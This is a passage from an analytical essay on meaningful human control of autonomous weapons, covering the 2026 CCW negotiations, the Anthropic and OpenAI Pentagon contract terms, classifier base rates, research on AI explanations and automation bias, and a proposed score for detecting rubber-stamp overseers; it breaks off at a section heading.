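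Israel objected even to the chair's weaker version because it feared that states might have to make a human determination for each specific use. It argued that the text should require a lawful result rather than a particular way of deciding. But the law on attacks also requires certain decisions. Britain pointed out in the same debate that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage. An attack could kill no civilians even if nobody made those judgements. However, Israel is not a party to the protocol, and it could argue that people make these judgements when they design the weapon and plan the mission.

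### The American position

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has consistently opposed describing the human role as either "context-appropriate human judgment and control" or "meaningful human control". In March 2026 it reportedly suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan objected in September to a standard of care because care describes how a person behaves, not what they have the capacity to do. A commander who diligently studies the available evidence and then launches a munition that nobody can redirect has taken care, whatever the munition does. Good faith has a similar limit. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado sincerely believed they were under attack, and better intentions would not have helped them.

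Besides its general formula, the American delegation named three measures that it considers always necessary when an attacker uses an autonomous weapon: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It found the chair's wording on limits too weak in one place, because being able to limit a weapon's effects doesn't satisfy the law if nobody does it. It also proposed a new measure under which people would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene, as the law requires.

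That proposal would have brought the text nearer to the minimal reading, but it applied only "to the extent feasible". This limit is reasonable for the sailor watching the Phalanx. But if feasibility doesn't cover the choice of weapon, a force can avoid the duty to intervene by buying munitions without radio links, even when versions with links could have been built.

The United States also wanted to replace timely deactivation with a rule from the CCW's protocol on mines, under which people would deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. This rule would not help an ambulance crew beside a targeted radar, because a munition approaching the radar would still serve its military purpose.

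### Strong words and optional measures

States also disagreed about whether the listed measures should be mandatory. Israel wanted to put the words "where appropriate" before the list, and Australia said it could not accept a text that required the measures in all circumstances. The ICRC held that every measure must apply to every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. It considered the list already a minimum, since it set no maximum area or flight time, and argued that making a minimum optional would leave it meaningless. Norway liked the chair's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, but this wording left the disagreement unresolved.

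A state's preferred wording may reveal little about the control it would accept, as China's position shows. China argued that human control should be a core element and preferred the original order of words, which put it on the same side as Pakistan and Norway. But it also wanted to remove duration, area and scale from the list of limits, leaving only the types of targets. It worried that the rule on mission parameters would lead to constant human control, and it would have required self-destruction and deactivation features only "as needed". Together, these proposals would have strengthened the text's general principle while weakening the means of applying it.

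Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told a preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce harm, according to another United Nations transcript. That may be true of particular weapons, but it is an argument for judging them by their results, and others cannot check those results when a state chooses its own form of control and keeps the records secret.

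The ICRC has campaigned for a treaty, but it agreed with several states that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. People must instead control the weapon's effects in a specific attack by anticipating, directing and limiting them. This is why the ICRC puts so much weight on restricting targets. In its August working paper, it complained that the draft had already dropped the limit to objects that are military by nature, and didn't prohibit weapons aimed at people. Such a weapon would have to recognise somebody who is wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which it could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

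Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on weapons that target people, but it was willing to leave that for treaty negotiations. In September it urged states to adopt the current draft or a stronger one, and to keep the limits on area, time, targets and engagements.

### What the September report kept and lost

The chair told delegates to "stop the clock" on the last evening, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report is therefore dated Friday 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. The UN disarmament office's page for the meeting lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

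When In den Bosch presented the report a week later, he said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. He said that it specifies how people exercise both and lists relevant measures, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His word order suggests that Israel and Britain got the inversion they wanted. The rule on mission parameters also seems to have survived in some form, since Türkiye commented on it just before the final session.

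According to Human Rights Watch, the group removed references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations from the report, so the human who assesses an attack has only the law to consider. Human Rights Watch also says the text now covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. The chair's summary seems a little broader, because Norway, for one, reads "law applicable in armed conflict" as including human rights law wherever that applies in war.

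The report also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A predictable weapon does what its users expect, and a reliable one does so consistently. Explainability lets people find out why a weapon selected a target, and traceability lets investigators reconstruct what happened. In August, the ICRC had counted these requirements among the essential parts of the draft because they help put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

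The remaining requirement, that people can understand the anticipated effects, may make up for part of this loss. It implies some predictability and reliability, because nobody can understand the likely effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. But it doesn't imply explainability or traceability. The munition in the harbour example had a known error rate of 1 percent on civilian radars, so a planner could estimate how many trawlers it would hit. She couldn't tell why it hit a particular trawler, which an investigator, or an engineer trying to prevent the next mistake, would need to know. These losses weaken the maximal reading more than the minimal one, because approval beforehand depends heavily on understanding the weapon.

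The four terms disappeared very late. They were still in the chair's revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in IHL, and he had added explanations to keep them acceptable. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions, but it doesn't say which states were behind which deletions. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. On 3 September the United States described its remaining concerns as technical ones about stating the law accurately. That would be a natural reason to oppose terms that IHL doesn't use, but it doesn't prove that the United States got them removed.

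The chair had already cut a paragraph against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the cut but accepted the draft.

Türkiye put its interpretation of the report on record before the group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understands the references to control and human judgement as creating no new legal standard and as not requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Few states had asked for constant direct control, and even Ireland's supporters denied wanting it. The denial of any new standard matters more. If other states read the report the same way, a weapon that already complies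 with IHL needs no additional human control, and the report mainly helps states explain how they comply.

### The mandate of 21 November

Support for negotiating a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. By the middle of the November review conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 supporting states (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

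These numbers mattered less than they would in a vote, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision. Mexico, Brazil, Panama, Ireland, Austria, Belgium and New Zealand pressed hardest for a binding treaty and wanted to finish negotiating it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the open questions. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and Türkiye said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

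The conference ended early on 21 November after an all-night session. Under the new mandate, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American as well as Russian opposition.

The mandate still goes beyond discussion, since it requires states to produce something. But it doesn't settle whether the result will be legally binding, or what people must know before an attack and be able to do after launch. These are separate problems, because a binding treaty could repeat the September wording and permit almost every existing weapon, while a nonbinding text that limited engagements and required a working link to the weapon could change how careful armies operate. Because decisions require consensus,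 a strong version of either is unlikely unless Russia and the United States change their positions.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The same problem arose in commercial contracts in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that operate without any human involvement. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic kept its two exceptions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

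OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. Under the part of the contract that OpenAI published, the department may not use the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic's exception named a kind of weapon and would have applied regardless of department policy, whereas OpenAI's clause depends on that policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgment but does not require a person in the loop, so the clause may forbid little that the department had not already forbidden.

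OpenAI said that it had other protections. It said the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a looser directive should not loosen the contract, and that the models run only in the cloud, not on board weapons. The cloud restriction is an obstacle to putting a model inside a munition that has to work without a communications link, but much less of one to using a program that lists two hundred buildings for an officer to approve, because that program can run in a data centre far from the war.

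## What an overseer must understand

The Geneva report of September 2026 requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but it leaves open what they have to know. An overseer, whether she approves, supervises or stops attacks, needs to know about four things:

- how the weapon works and where it fails
- what it is doing now
- what the target and its surroundings are
- what will follow if someone stops the weapon or lets it run

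A person can know three of these well and still make a fatal mistake about the fourth. The officer near Karbala in 2003 misunderstood what his weapon was doing because he didn't realise it was in automatic mode. The crew that shot down the Tornado knew too little about how their system could fail. According to the Ministry of Defence, their training had focused on generic threats rather than on false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* adds that the Patriot system also had no data specific to Iraq, where no enemy aircraft were flying and an anti-radiation missile was therefore unlikely.

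Near Karbala, the consequences of firing were also easy to misjudge. The missile on the screen didn't exist, but firing at it could still endanger a real aircraft. Hawley explains that the interceptor switches on its own seeker as it approaches its expected target. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18.

An overseer can be wrong about the target even when all the evidence agrees. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting software make the decision.

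Philosophers traditionally define knowledge as true belief with a good justification. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies this definition to soldiers. A soldier who decides that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him may be right, but only by luck, since the organisation treats fighters too. In a harder case, a soldier in a tank holds fire because a normally reliable data feed shows people walking past the target. An enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one, but people happen to be walking past. The soldier's belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she would believe the same if the street were empty. An overseer therefore needs some reason to think that her screen would look different if the target were something else.

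### How much information is enough?

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked at how armed forces already use weapons and derived a test with three parts:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

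The test sets a lower standard than ICRAC's "full contextual and situational awareness". A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and know only what the sensors report. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is in control, because the pilot combines those reports with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

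The officer with the list of two hundred buildings passes the first part only if she makes an informed decision about each building instead of clicking through the list. She probably fails the second part, since she sees little beyond the program's recommendation. Horowitz and Scharre don't expect every operator to have the complete picture, and they let her rely on other people's decisions. If an analyst has established what a building is for and a lawyer has checked it, she can rely on their work. But a program can't take responsibility for its share of the decision, so she can't rely on its list in the same way. The third part depends on whether anyone tested the program on buildings like these and taught her which mistakes it makes.

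In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the legal scholar Masoud Zamani objects that training describes the operator's competence, not the degree of control over the weapon. He is right that even an excellent operator has little control over a weapon that doesn't respond to her commands. But Hawley's experience with the Patriot suggests that good controls are just as useless without training, so the third part needs to include both training and controls.

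The test's bigger weakness is in its second part, which defines enough information as whatever the operator needs to act lawfully. Every dispute about what the law demands is therefore also a dispute about how much information is enough. For example, Sari and the ICRC would disagree about what the crew of a loitering munition must have verified at launch. Horowitz and Scharre present their criteria as "merely a starting point" in a shorter version for the website Just Security.

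### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone with a severe phobia causes his own behaviour but doesn't control it in this sense, because good reasons can't change it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions for meaningful human control by treating a weapon as part of the process through which people act.

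One condition for meaningful human control, called tracking, is that the people and the weapon together must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity.

The crew of the loitering munition that targets air-defence radars have a reason to attack a radar if it is military, but the munition responds to a radar signal. On an empty coast, a matching signal comes from a military radar, so the munition hits what the crew have reason to hit. Near the fishing harbour, it could attack a trawler, because a trawler's navigation radar can produce a signal that the munition treats as a match. The test for tracking is whether the munition would have held off if the object had been a trawler. If it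 wouldn't have, hitting a military radar was partly luck.

Engineers can improve tracking with a better sensor, and planners can improve it by choosing where to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists. A city could put such cars in separate lanes, away from cyclists. Similarly, planners could give the munition a search area without trawlers.

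The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the munition's engineers know that it can mistake one radar for another but assume that the launch crew will allow for this. The crew accept responsibility for the attack but believe that the munition doesn't make such mistakes. No single person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the munition fails this condition.

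That is stricter than the Horowitz and Scharre test, which lets several people each hold part of the necessary knowledge. The harbour example supports tracing here, because the engineer's warning about radars was useless until it reached somebody who knew about the trawlers. But a designer on another continent could satisfy tracing without knowing anything about this coast. Tracing would be a better standard if the person also had to be able to change or prevent the attack.

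It is also hard to find a commander who could meet this standard. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. His list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the general's staff could switch it off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite Saxon, doubt that commanders can assess all this just because a procedure tells them to.

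Neither condition guarantees that an attack is right. A commander who wants the military advantage might knowingly send a weapon that can't spare civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that she has meaningful control over the weapon, which is why a court could convict her.

### Is it easier to stop an attack than to approve one?

An overseer needs only a doubt to stop an attack, whereas approving it means vouching for it. The legal presumption that a doubtful target is a civilian also favours caution. The operator of a loitering munition can therefore call off an attack because something on the screen looks odd, even if she can't say what.

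A supervisor with a veto has to pick out the one bad engagement among many that look normal before the time to veto it runs out, whereas a person who approves attacks is asked about a particular object. Hawley writes that operators often need "a deep knowledge of the complex systems under their control" to intervene appropriately, including how the control software determines what the system does. Simulators are of limited help because it is difficult to train for the extreme situations in which people most need to step in.

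How sure she must be depends on what stopping would cost. If c is the cost of stopping a sound attack and h is the harm of letting a mistaken one go ahead, she should stop it when

chance of a mistake > c ÷ (c + h)

For the sailor at the ship's gun, this again gives 96 percent. If the munition's operator thinks a strike on civilians would be fifty times as bad as losing the chance to hit a radar, her threshold is 1 ÷ 51, about 2 percent.

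An operator needs little knowledge to stop an attack when stopping does little harm. The operator can act on a faint suspicion and look into it afterwards. The sailor must be almost certain what the object is before he halts the gun, because halting it could let a missile through. That takes at least as much knowledge as approving a shot would. Both must also know roughly how much harm stopping would do, which is c. It is lower if another ship can shoot down the missile, and higher if a munition that breaks off its attack will come down on a town.

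### What a stated accuracy leaves out

Suppose a munition searches a valley with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Its classifier, the software that sorts objects into kinds, correctly identifies 95 percent of military vehicles and 95 percent of civilian ones. It flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles, but it also flags 5 percent of the 980 civilian ones, or 49. Only 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28 percent, are right.

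If engineers raise its accuracy on civilian vehicles to 99 percent, it flags about 10 of them, and the share of alerts that are right rises to about 66 percent. A third of the alerts are still wrong. The result depends heavily on how many of the vehicles are military:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Alerts that are right, at 95% accuracy on civilian vehicles | Alerts that are right, at 99% accuracy on civilian vehicles |
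|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 99% |
| 200 | 83% | 96% |
| 20 | 28% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% |

An overseer who knows only that the classifier is 95 percent accurate will probably assume that each alert has a 95 percent chance of being right. In this example, that is true only where half the vehicles are military. If she approves every alert in the valley, she approves attacks on 49 civilian vehicles. Under the 2 percent threshold from the previous example, she should refuse any attack based only on such an alert, even with the better classifier.

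She also can't easily work out the local mix of military and civilian vehicles from the number of alerts. With 20 military vehicles in the valley, she gets 68 alerts, and with none she would still get about 50. If the classifier does slightly worse on the local tractors than it did in tests, and wrongly flags 7 percent of civilian vehicles instead of 5, she would get 70 alerts without any military vehicles in the valley. Somebody has to find out by other means what drives through the valley.

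A second sensor can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent. Suppose another sensor, also 95 percent accurate, checks the 68 flagged vehicles. It confirms about 18 of the military ones and only 2 or 3 of the civilian ones, so 88 percent of the remaining alerts are right. But if both sensors misidentify the same tractors, the second confirms every alert and the share that are right stays at 28 percent. The overseer sees two sensors in agreement in both cases, and so needs to know whether they fail for the same reasons, much as Ramos needed to know whether his snipers and machine-gun team could be making the same mistake.

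The Patriot faced a far more lopsided mix, with over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* treats this imbalance as a large part of the difficulty. The Defense Science Board also pointed out that up to 60 batteries were monitoring the airspace, so several could make a mistake about the same aircraft. It estimated that there were millions of chances for such a mistake, so even a very rare error could occur and kill someone.

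### What machine learning adds

In older weapons, engineers usually write the rules, such as one telling a ship's gun to treat any object approaching above a certain speed as a threat. With machine learning, they supply labelled examples, and a training process adjusts the software until its outputs match the labels. Nobody has to choose the features the software relies on, and often nobody knows what they are.

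Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but people found that it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. More tests with the same kind of photographs would have made people more confident in the program without exposing the problem.

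Conditions in war constantly differ from the training data. Vehicles burn, collect mud or carry furniture, and enemies disguise them. UNIDIR warns that poor, scarce or biased data can make military AI behave unpredictably and even break the law. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The pictures may look almost the same, and a soldier would have to infer the difference from context.

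Many classifiers also attach a confidence score to each answer, which an overseer can easily misread. A classifier trained to recognise only tanks, lorries and buses typically has to divide 100 percent among those three. If it is shown a combine harvester, it may output "tank, 92 percent", because the harvester looks more like a tank than a lorry or a bus. The score doesn't account for the possibility that the object is none of the three.

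Scores can mislead even about familiar objects. Engineers call a score calibrated if, for example, 95 percent of the answers scored at 95 percent are right. But that holds only for a mix of objects like the one they tested. If half the test vehicles were military, a score of 95 percent means that the evidence favours "military" by 19 to 1. In the valley, where civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, the display would still read 95 percent for the same evidence, but the chance that the vehicle is military would be only 28 percent.

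### Do explanations help?

An overseer who can see why a program recommends a target might catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested this idea on people who use AI advice for other tasks, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are mostly discouraging.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people use advice from an AI that draws on several kinds of data. The advice came either as one overall recommendation or broken down by kind of data, and either with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. They did not measurably help people reject wrong advice, which people overrode 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. People also corrected wrong advice measurably less often when it was broken down by kind of data, so showing an overseer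 a separate recommendation from each sensor may make errors harder to catch.

The effect of explanations also depends on how often the advice is right. If both changes are real, explanations raise the share of correct decisions by about 4 percentage points when the advice is right 90 percent of the time, but lower it very slightly when the advice is right only 28 percent of the time, as in the valley.

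*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people an AI's prediction alone with showing them a prediction and an explanation written by a large language model. People relied on the AI more when they read an explanation. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a result the researchers had set out to test.

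In a smaller experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual reasoning puzzles, answering once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.67 percent of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.81 to 62.04 percent. With only 206 pairs of answers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had told participants that the AI was about 76 percent accurate, but this figure combined two models, which scored 87.9 and 62.5 percent, so participants couldn't tell from it how far to trust either one.

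The form of an explanation also affects whether people trust a wrong suggestion, and the effect varies with their experience of AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. Text explanations led 73.3 percent of people without experience of AI to trust a wrong suggestion. Among people with experience, text misled 36.9 percent and bar charts misled 59.0 percent. Using one format for every operator would therefore mislead some of them more than necessary.

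However, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, cites earlier research in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable. It also reports that people are more likely to question a decision if its visual and written explanations conflict. But if the decision is correct and the explanation is flawed, most people try to make sense of the flaw instead of doubting the decision.

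None of these experiments involved soldiers or weapons, and trained overseers might do better. Still, most of the explanations were arguments for the AI's answer, so it isn't surprising that people found them convincing. An explanation that marked the snow behind the wolf would be more useful, because the overseer could check it against her own knowledge. For the munition, an explanation could show which features of the signal matched the profile and which did not.

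### Inner workings or tested reliability?

Some researchers want people to understand the machine itself. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, make it a condition of meaningful human control that people understand how an AI system makes decisions. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports a consensus that an autonomous weapon must be "predictable, reliable and transparent". Any such consensus among researchers did not extend to the governments in Geneva, which dropped predictability, reliability and explainability from their text in 2026.

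*Through a Glass, Darkly* separates several of these properties under the heading of transparency, and Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, asks about both predictability and understandability. Neither property guarantees the other. We can understand how a die works without being able to predict the next throw, and a classifier that nobody can explain may behave very predictably on a coast where engineers have tested it thousands of times.

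Many people think an overseer only needs to know how reliable a weapon has been in tests. Sailors don't need to understand how a radar processes its signals as long as they know when it works. An overseer also gains little from inspecting the millions of numbers inside a neural network, the kind of software that machine learning often produces. If a munition has been tested against a thousand radars like the ones it will face, in similar conditions, and has almost never selected the wrong target, that record seems more useful to her than an explanation of its design.

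The reply is only as strong as the tests behind it. If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. After 300 faultless trials with civilian vehicles, the error rate could still be 1 percent, which would mean about ten false alerts in the valley. To be confident of fewer than one, testers would need around 3,000 faultless trials, all with the sort of vehicle that people drive there. And if the valley differs from the test site in some unnoticed way that affects the classifier, even a large number of trials is weak evidence of its error rate there.

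William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, worries in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning may later produce a disastrous one. He thinks people can usually identify a human mistake, understand it and learn from it, while an opaque system may keep repeating its own. He nevertheless expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree and to require more of it where failure would have worse consequences. He would demand complete confidence for a decision to use nuclear weapons, and high or very high confidence for other uses of force.

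An overseer needs to know that the wolf program looked for snow, but not how it calculated its answers. She could then judge when to distrust it, which she couldn't do from an accuracy figure. She should also know which features the munition responds to, which harmless objects share them, and in what conditions engineers tested it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly want designers to define explicitly where a system can operate and where it ought to. Engineers and investigators need a deeper understanding, because they have to find out why a particular strike went wrong and prevent it from happening again.

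If engineers can't find out what a classifier responds to, the case for using the weapon rests entirely on its tested reliability and holds only in places very like the test site. That may be good enough for a gun at sea that fires at fast missiles, but it is much less convincing for a munition over a road, where the traffic changes by the hour.

The overseer also needs a way to learn that the weapon has left familiar conditions or broken down. Boothby wants testers to check whether a system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed, whether from a fault, a hacker or a misunderstood task. But the wolf program worked as trained, so an alarm for malfunctions would not have gone off.

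Commanders will rarely discover such weaknesses themselves. Boothby points out that they are entitled to assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits in the weapons review or the instructions for use. For the coastal munition, those instructions would have to mention ships' radars, because a commander who reads only an error rate has no reason to ask about trawlers.

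## What a rubber stamp is, and how often overseers become one

If an overseer knows that a program confuses trawlers' radars with military ones but still approves every target it recommends, her knowledge makes no difference to the attack.

A rubber stamp is an overseer whose approval hardly depends on whether the recommendation is right. The test is whether she would have refused if the recommendation had been wrong. One correct strike can't answer that, but a long series of recommendations can:

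score = share of wrong recommendations she refuses − share of right recommendations she refuses

Statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to judge medical tests. An overseer scores 1 if she refuses every wrong recommendation and no right ones, and 0 if she refuses both at the same rate, because her refusals then don't depend on whether the recommendation is right.

Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong:

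| Overseer | Wrong ones refused (of 10) | Right ones refused (of 90) | Approval rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses 5% at random | 0.5 | 4.5 | 95% | 0 |
| Refuses 12% at random | 1.2 | 10.8 | 88% | 0 |
| Checks carefully | 8 | 4 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Never makes a mistake | 10 | 0 | 90% | 1 |

The careful overseer refuses 80 percent of the wrong recommendations and about 4 percent of the right ones, a difference of 0.76. She has the same approval rate as someone who refuses 12 percent at random, but only 2 of the 88 attacks she approves are mistakes, compared with about 9 of the 88 that the random refuser approves. The perfect overseer approves more than either of them. If the program were wrong only once in a thousand times, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9 percent of its recommendations, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that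 an overseer is a rubber stamp.

The US government told the Geneva talks about an operator who approves strikes by reflex. That operator would score 0 even if his controls worked perfectly. But a quick decision isn't necessarily a reflex, since an experienced sailor may recognise a missile in two seconds and score well. An officer may also stare at a picture of a building for ten minutes and learn nothing from it.

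A score of 0 isn't always the overseer's fault either. The sailor who has to be 96 percent sure of a mistake before he halts his gun may be right never to halt it, but then he does little to prevent its mistakes.

To use this measure, somebody has to find out which recommendations were wrong, and in war that often takes months or never happens. Armed forces could instead slip known mistakes into an overseer's queue, with a safeguard that prevents any strike based on them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures of fictitious weapons to X-ray images. Armed forces would need many planted mistakes, though, because an overseer who catches 8 out of 10 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

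### Why people approve wrong recommendations

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets, describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice from the machine, as when the officer with the list approves a school as a target because the program labels it a barracks. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a supervisor lets a munition dive at a bus.

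Complacency is a lapse of attention, as when an overseer stops checking a program that has been right all week. It makes both kinds of error more likely, but automation bias can also affect an attentive overseer who sees evidence against the recommendation and trusts the machine anyway.

A more accurate program can make complacency worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more complacency errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because an accurate program's mistakes take so long to find. If a program is wrong once in a thousand times and a proper check takes ten minutes, an officer will spend about 167 hours checking, on average, to find one mistake.

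People also sometimes reject a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it and shot the aircraft down. Training that only teaches people to distrust computers could therefore lower their score by making them refuse good advice as well as bad.

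An overseer can also approve a wrong recommendation without trusting the machine at all:

- She may be in a hurry. She would have noticed the playground if she had been able to look for another minute.
- She may be afraid of blame. If she rejects a real target, her superiors will ask why, whereas if she approves a wrong one, she can point to the program.
- She may be following orders. Her commander has told the staff to treat the list as approved.
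- She may have nothing to check the recommendation against, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

These overseers can all have the same low score, but they need different remedies. One way to tell the causes apart is to ask the officer privately what she thought of each building. If she doubted a target and signed anyway, the cause was probably fear or orders. If she changes her mind when given another ten minutes with the same evidence, the cause was haste. Automation bias is the better explanation if she had time, was free to refuse and had the contrary evidence in front of her. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction for orders, arguing that if procedures require soldiers to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who chose those procedures are at fault.

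### Experiments on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey images, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol that marked enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot described itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

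| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with them, participants almost never changed their answer. A random adviser is right half the time, so an overseer's score is twice her final accuracy minus 1. If participants' first answers were about equally accurate whether the robot then agreed or disagreed, they scored roughly 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second. They would have scored 0.44 and 0.30 by ignoring the robot.

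The robot's appearance had little effect on how often people changed their answers. In the second experiment, people changed their identification 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and 67.9 percent of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed. This is relevant to armed forces because most of their software looks like the text box. People's confidence in their first answer mattered more than the robot's appearance. In the first experiment, participants who changed their answer had been about 49 percent confident in it, while those who kept it had been 66 percent confident. People were also less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy".

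Some of this deference was arguably reasonable. Participants had only a hazy memory to rely on, nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, and the robot had introduced itself as a partner programmed to process images. Anyone who reasonably believed that the robot saw better than they did should have deferred to it at least some of the time. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that they did not recruit soldiers. The experiments show how easily uncertain people defer to a confident-sounding machine, even when its advice is useless.

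### Experiments with cadets

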